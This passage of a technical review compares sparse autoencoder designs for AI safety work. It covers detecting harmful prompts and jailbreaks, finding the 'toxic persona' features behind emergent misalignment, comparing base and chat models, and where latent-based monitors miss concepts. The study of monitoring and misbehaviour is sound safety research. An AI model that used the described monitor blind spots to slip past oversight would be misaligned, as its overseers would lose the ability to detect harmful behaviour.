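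The training set had 4,046 prompts, combining harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The test set had 3,850 prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks. The study also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as ones that only asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The language model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the autoencoders used JumpReLU.

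The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which contains everything that the active latents represent. Its AUROC was at most 0.002 lower than that of the probe on the original activations for prompts similar to the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. A typical harmful prompt there would score below about 5% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% or less for the original probe. Choosing more or better latents could not recover this loss, because the information is missing from the reconstruction.

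JumpReLU may not be the cause of this. Smith and colleagues didn't repeat the harmful-intent test with Top-K or BatchTopK. They suggest that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the dictionary might lack some of the relevant directions, or that its latents might represent them badly. They also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes outperformed latents at detecting deception.

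Taking the highest score over all tokens generally worked best, but reading only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the language model gathers information about harmfulness at that marker. If it also does so in much longer prompts, a monitor could check one position instead of thousands and avoid most of the false alarms that come from checking every token.

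Latents did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, which probably improved the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws, but could also find them by checking which texts a linear probe scored highest.

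### Removing a misleading cue

A linear probe needs labelled examples that separate the intended concept from misleading cues. In a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that autoencoders may be most useful when nobody has such examples. For example, a classifier meant to recognise professions may learn to recognise gender instead if nearly all the nurses in its training data are women and nearly all the professors are men. Someone could inspect the latents that the classifier relies on and remove those related to gender, without any data in which gender and profession vary separately.

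The test of spurious correlation removal in *SAEBench* measures how well this works. A score of 0 means that removing the latents didn't help, and 1 means that it helped as much as training on clean data would have. Stępień and colleagues ran the test on Gemma 2 2B and removed two latents each time:

| Target budget | Top-K | BatchTopK | SoftSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.178 |
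| 40 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.139 | 0.195 |
| 80 | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.203 |
| 160 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.130 | 0.210 |
| 320 | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.178 | 0.210 |

Matryoshka is ahead at every budget. It leads BatchTopK by 0.07 to 0.11, well above Chanin's rough threshold of 0.03 for a reliable difference. This lead probably comes from nesting.

By comparison, it makes little difference whether the budget is fixed or varies between tokens. Top-K and BatchTopK perform similarly at the larger budgets too. SoftSAE does better than both at budgets of 40, 160 and 320, but not at 80.

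A related test measures whether removing a class's latents harms the classifier for that class without harming those for other classes. Matryoshka also led on this test at budgets from 20 to 160. At 320, SoftSAE scored 0.250, Matryoshka 0.178 and Top-K 0.174. Nesting seems to help most at the budgets where it also reduces absorption. This makes sense because an absorbed concept is spread over several latents, so removing two of them leaves part of it behind.

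Even Matryoshka's best score is only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Neither test involves dangerous concepts, so the results are indirect evidence about safety.

### Hazardous proteins

Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, report a case where latents appeared to work better than raw activations for telling virulent proteins, such as toxins, from harmless ones. They studied RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how proteins fold. They used Matryoshka autoencoders with BatchTopK selection and an average of 80 active latents.

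The main dataset had 275 pairs of hazardous and harmless proteins. Related proteins often have similar structures, so a probe could do well simply by recognising a family it had seen in training. To prevent this, Yu and Olson kept each family entirely in either the training data or the test data. These are the resulting AUROC scores:

| Model and block | Dataset | Raw activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
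| RFdiffusion3, block 6 | Main | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| RFdiffusion3, block 8 | Main | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| RFdiffusion3, block 12 | Main | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 12 | Main | 0.738 | 0.706 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 16 | Main | 0.776 | 0.758 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 12 | Larger toxin set | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 16 | Larger toxin set | 0.803 | 0.820 |

Yu and Olson emphasise the improvement of 0.054 at block 12 of RFdiffusion3. But this could easily be chance, because the standard deviations across the five test splits were 0.136 for raw activations and 0.102 for latents. Across the whole table, latents are ahead in four comparisons and behind in three.

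The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.819, about the same as the probe that used all the latents. That figure is probably too high, because Yu and Olson chose the latent from 12,288 using the same proteins on which they scored it. The latent does point to specific parts of a protein, whereas a probe that averages over the whole protein provides only a score. On a viper neurotoxin, the latent's three highest values were all in a single helix, which a biologist could then check.

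The study didn't include other sparsity rules. It shows that a nested autoencoder with a variable budget can be competitive with raw activations on a hazardous concept, but not that nesting or the variable budget was the reason.

### Searching for the cause of misbehaviour

Autoencoders have been more successful at searching. Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They proceeded in four steps:

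1. They ran the model before and after the harmful training on 44 prompts that tend to produce misaligned answers, and calculated each latent's average activation.
2. They ranked the latents by how much this average had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned. This left ten latents with the strongest effects, and subtracting their directions made misaligned models behave better.
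4. They read the texts that activated those ten latents most strongly.

The latent with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Several other latents responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters in its original training, and that the bad examples then led it to do so more generally.

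The rise in the toxic persona latent separated all the misaligned models Wang and colleagues examined from the aligned ones. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the latent also gave an early warning. Its activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while their tests of the model's answers showed no misalignment until 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

This kind of search can succeed despite misses that would make a monitor unreliable. If the toxic persona latent were absorbed on a fifth of the tokens where its concept is present, and those tokens were otherwise typical, its average activation would rise by 20% less. That might lower its rank but would rarely hide it completely. Averaging over many tokens also makes it matter less whether a faint concept narrowly passes or misses a threshold. The choice between a fixed and a variable budget should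 therefore matter less here than in monitoring.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it readily, and compared two versions of a model separated by only a short period of training. They cite Anthropic's 2025 audit for hidden objectives as an example of the harder task of finding a problem nobody has identified. But in one respect their method needed less prior knowledge than this suggests. When they ranked latents using only the training examples, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, a list short enough for an investigator to read through.

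*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later reported a similar pattern in four other models, using three kinds of harmful training data. Only 7% to 27% of latents changed their average activation at all, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while latents for refusal, empathetic language and responding to a crisis became less active. A search that lists only the largest increases would miss the latents that became less active.

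### Comparing a base model with its chat version

The sparsity rule made a clear difference in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025). A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each latent has one activation, $a_j$, but two directions, $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$, one for each model. If the base direction has almost zero length, the latent seems to represent something that only the chat model has. A researcher looking for dangerous changes would check such latents first.

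Minder and colleagues found that many of them are artefacts of the L1 penalty, which for crosscoders is

$$\lambda\sum_j a_j\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big).$$

The penalty causes two kinds of error. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink the base direction to zero, just as an ordinary L1 penalty switches off a weak latent. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept between two latents, one for each model. With directions of length one and an activation of 3, a shared latent has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, and two separate latents have a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK does, because the pair uses two places in the budget instead of one.

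The experiment used an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, both with an average L0 of 100, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To check whether a latent was specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues measured how much of its direction was also present in the base model's activations. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-specific latents failed this check, while most of the equivalent latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

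They then tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the chat model. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that appeared most specific to the chat model and divided them in half. Near the start of a response, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap and the less specific half closed 6%. Ranking the L1 latents in the same way did not usefully predict their effects.

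This is good evidence against using an L1 penalty to compare models, but not for a variable budget, because the number of active latents varies under an L1 penalty too. Top-K also counts a pair of latents as two towards its budget and doesn't shrink directions, so it might remove the artefacts equally well.

The BatchTopK latents included several relevant to safety research, such as one for false statements by the user and several related to refusal. The refusal latents were quite specific. One responded to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded to a user who disliked French people but did not activate on a question about building a bomb. Someone who found only the second latent and used it as a general "refusal" monitor would miss the bomb question.

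The latents also don't capture everything that changed. Over full responses, the part of the activations the crosscoders failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the reconstruction did. The latents captured this difference much better near the start of a response, where the chat model's behaviour differs most from the base model's. A search through the latents can therefore find real changes, but finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

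### What recent public suites use

McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2 because it gives slightly better reconstruction at a given sparsity and lets them control how often individual latents are active. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the benefit of the suite's Matryoshka training is that it reduces feature absorption. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page adds that this training helps autoencoders detect more useful concepts.

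Control over frequency could help with monitoring, because a latent that is active on a tenth of all tokens is a poor alarm for a rare concept. An ordinary L0 penalty controls only the average frequency, so it allows a few latents to be active very often if the others are active less. Smith and colleagues had therefore added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. For a latent active on a share $f$ of tokens, the penalty is then proportional to

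$$f+\frac{f^2}{f_0},$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $f_0=0.1$, a latent active on 1% of tokens has a penalty 10% higher than before, and one active on half of all tokens has a penalty six times as high. A strong version of this idea removed every latent above 10% from the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders.

It is unclear whether this improves detection. Smith and colleagues warn that the penalty might split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. That concern is more serious because Sun and colleagues found evidence that many dense latents reflect something real in the language model.

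The suite's budget is also less flexible than its use of JumpReLU suggests, because training uses a squared penalty around a target $L^*$, like the one in *Jumping Ahead*:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\big(\|\mathbf{a}\|_0-L^*\big)^2 .$$

As McDougall and colleagues write it, the formula applies to each activation separately, which brings back some of Top-K's uniformity. With a target of 50 active latents, the penalty is $100\lambda$ for a token with 100 and $64\lambda$ for a token with 10.

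The suite's recommended L0 of 30 to 60 may be reasonable for searching, because a short list of active latents is easier to read. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor would work better with the suite's higher L0 setting of about 90 to 150.

Another public collection, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, combines Matryoshka training with BatchTopK and covers three Gemma models. Its inner dictionaries are narrower than those in the original Matryoshka work, to make the most frequent latents easier to study. Both suites combine nesting with a variable budget, but their use of this combination does not prove that it detects dangerous concepts well. McDougall and colleagues list detecting jailbreaks and checking whether a model is planning deceptively among the open problems their suite might help with.

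### Which design for which use?

None of these studies compares sparsity rules on a safety-relevant concept at the same L0, so any ranking has to rely on indirect evidence.

| Use | Best supported choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with labelled examples | A linear probe on raw activations | Strong |
| Monitoring, without suitable labels | Matryoshka with JumpReLU or BatchTopK, at a fairly high L0 | Moderate for nesting, weak for the variable budget |
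| Comparing two versions of a model | BatchTopK, or another rule without an L1 penalty | Strong against L1, weak between the others |
| Searching one model for rare concepts | No clear choice | Weak |

When labels are available for monitoring, the linear probe also requires much less compute than an autoencoder. Latents are still useful for checking the training data, as the question-mark example showed.

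Without suitable labels, a researcher has to choose a latent by its description and examples, which is when absorption is hardest to notice. Nesting therefore matters more than the choice between a fixed and a variable budget. Among designs without nesting, JumpReLU has a slight advantage because each latent has its own threshold and because it did better than BatchTopK in sparse probing at high L0. Top-K ranks last of the three because a latent can switch off when other concepts enter the text. A researcher who can read pre-activations directly has less reason to prefer any of the three.

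Researchers have the least to guide them when they search a single model for rare concepts, because there is no earlier version to compare with and the dictionary may lack the concept. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues in which most concepts were rare, Top-K recovered far more of them than BatchTopK or JumpReLU, which missed over 90% despite explaining about 71% of the variance. If language models resemble that test, a fixed budget could be better for this search, even though an adaptive budget ranks higher for monitoring.

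A direct comparison would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could train Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders with and without nesting, match their average L0, and test them on prompts like those Smith and colleagues used. They would need many more harmless prompts, because a set of 3,850 is too small to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. They would also need to report recall separately for each language, topic and type of request, since a monitor with an overall recall of 0.8 could be missing a fifth of the harmful prompts in every category or all of them in a single category.
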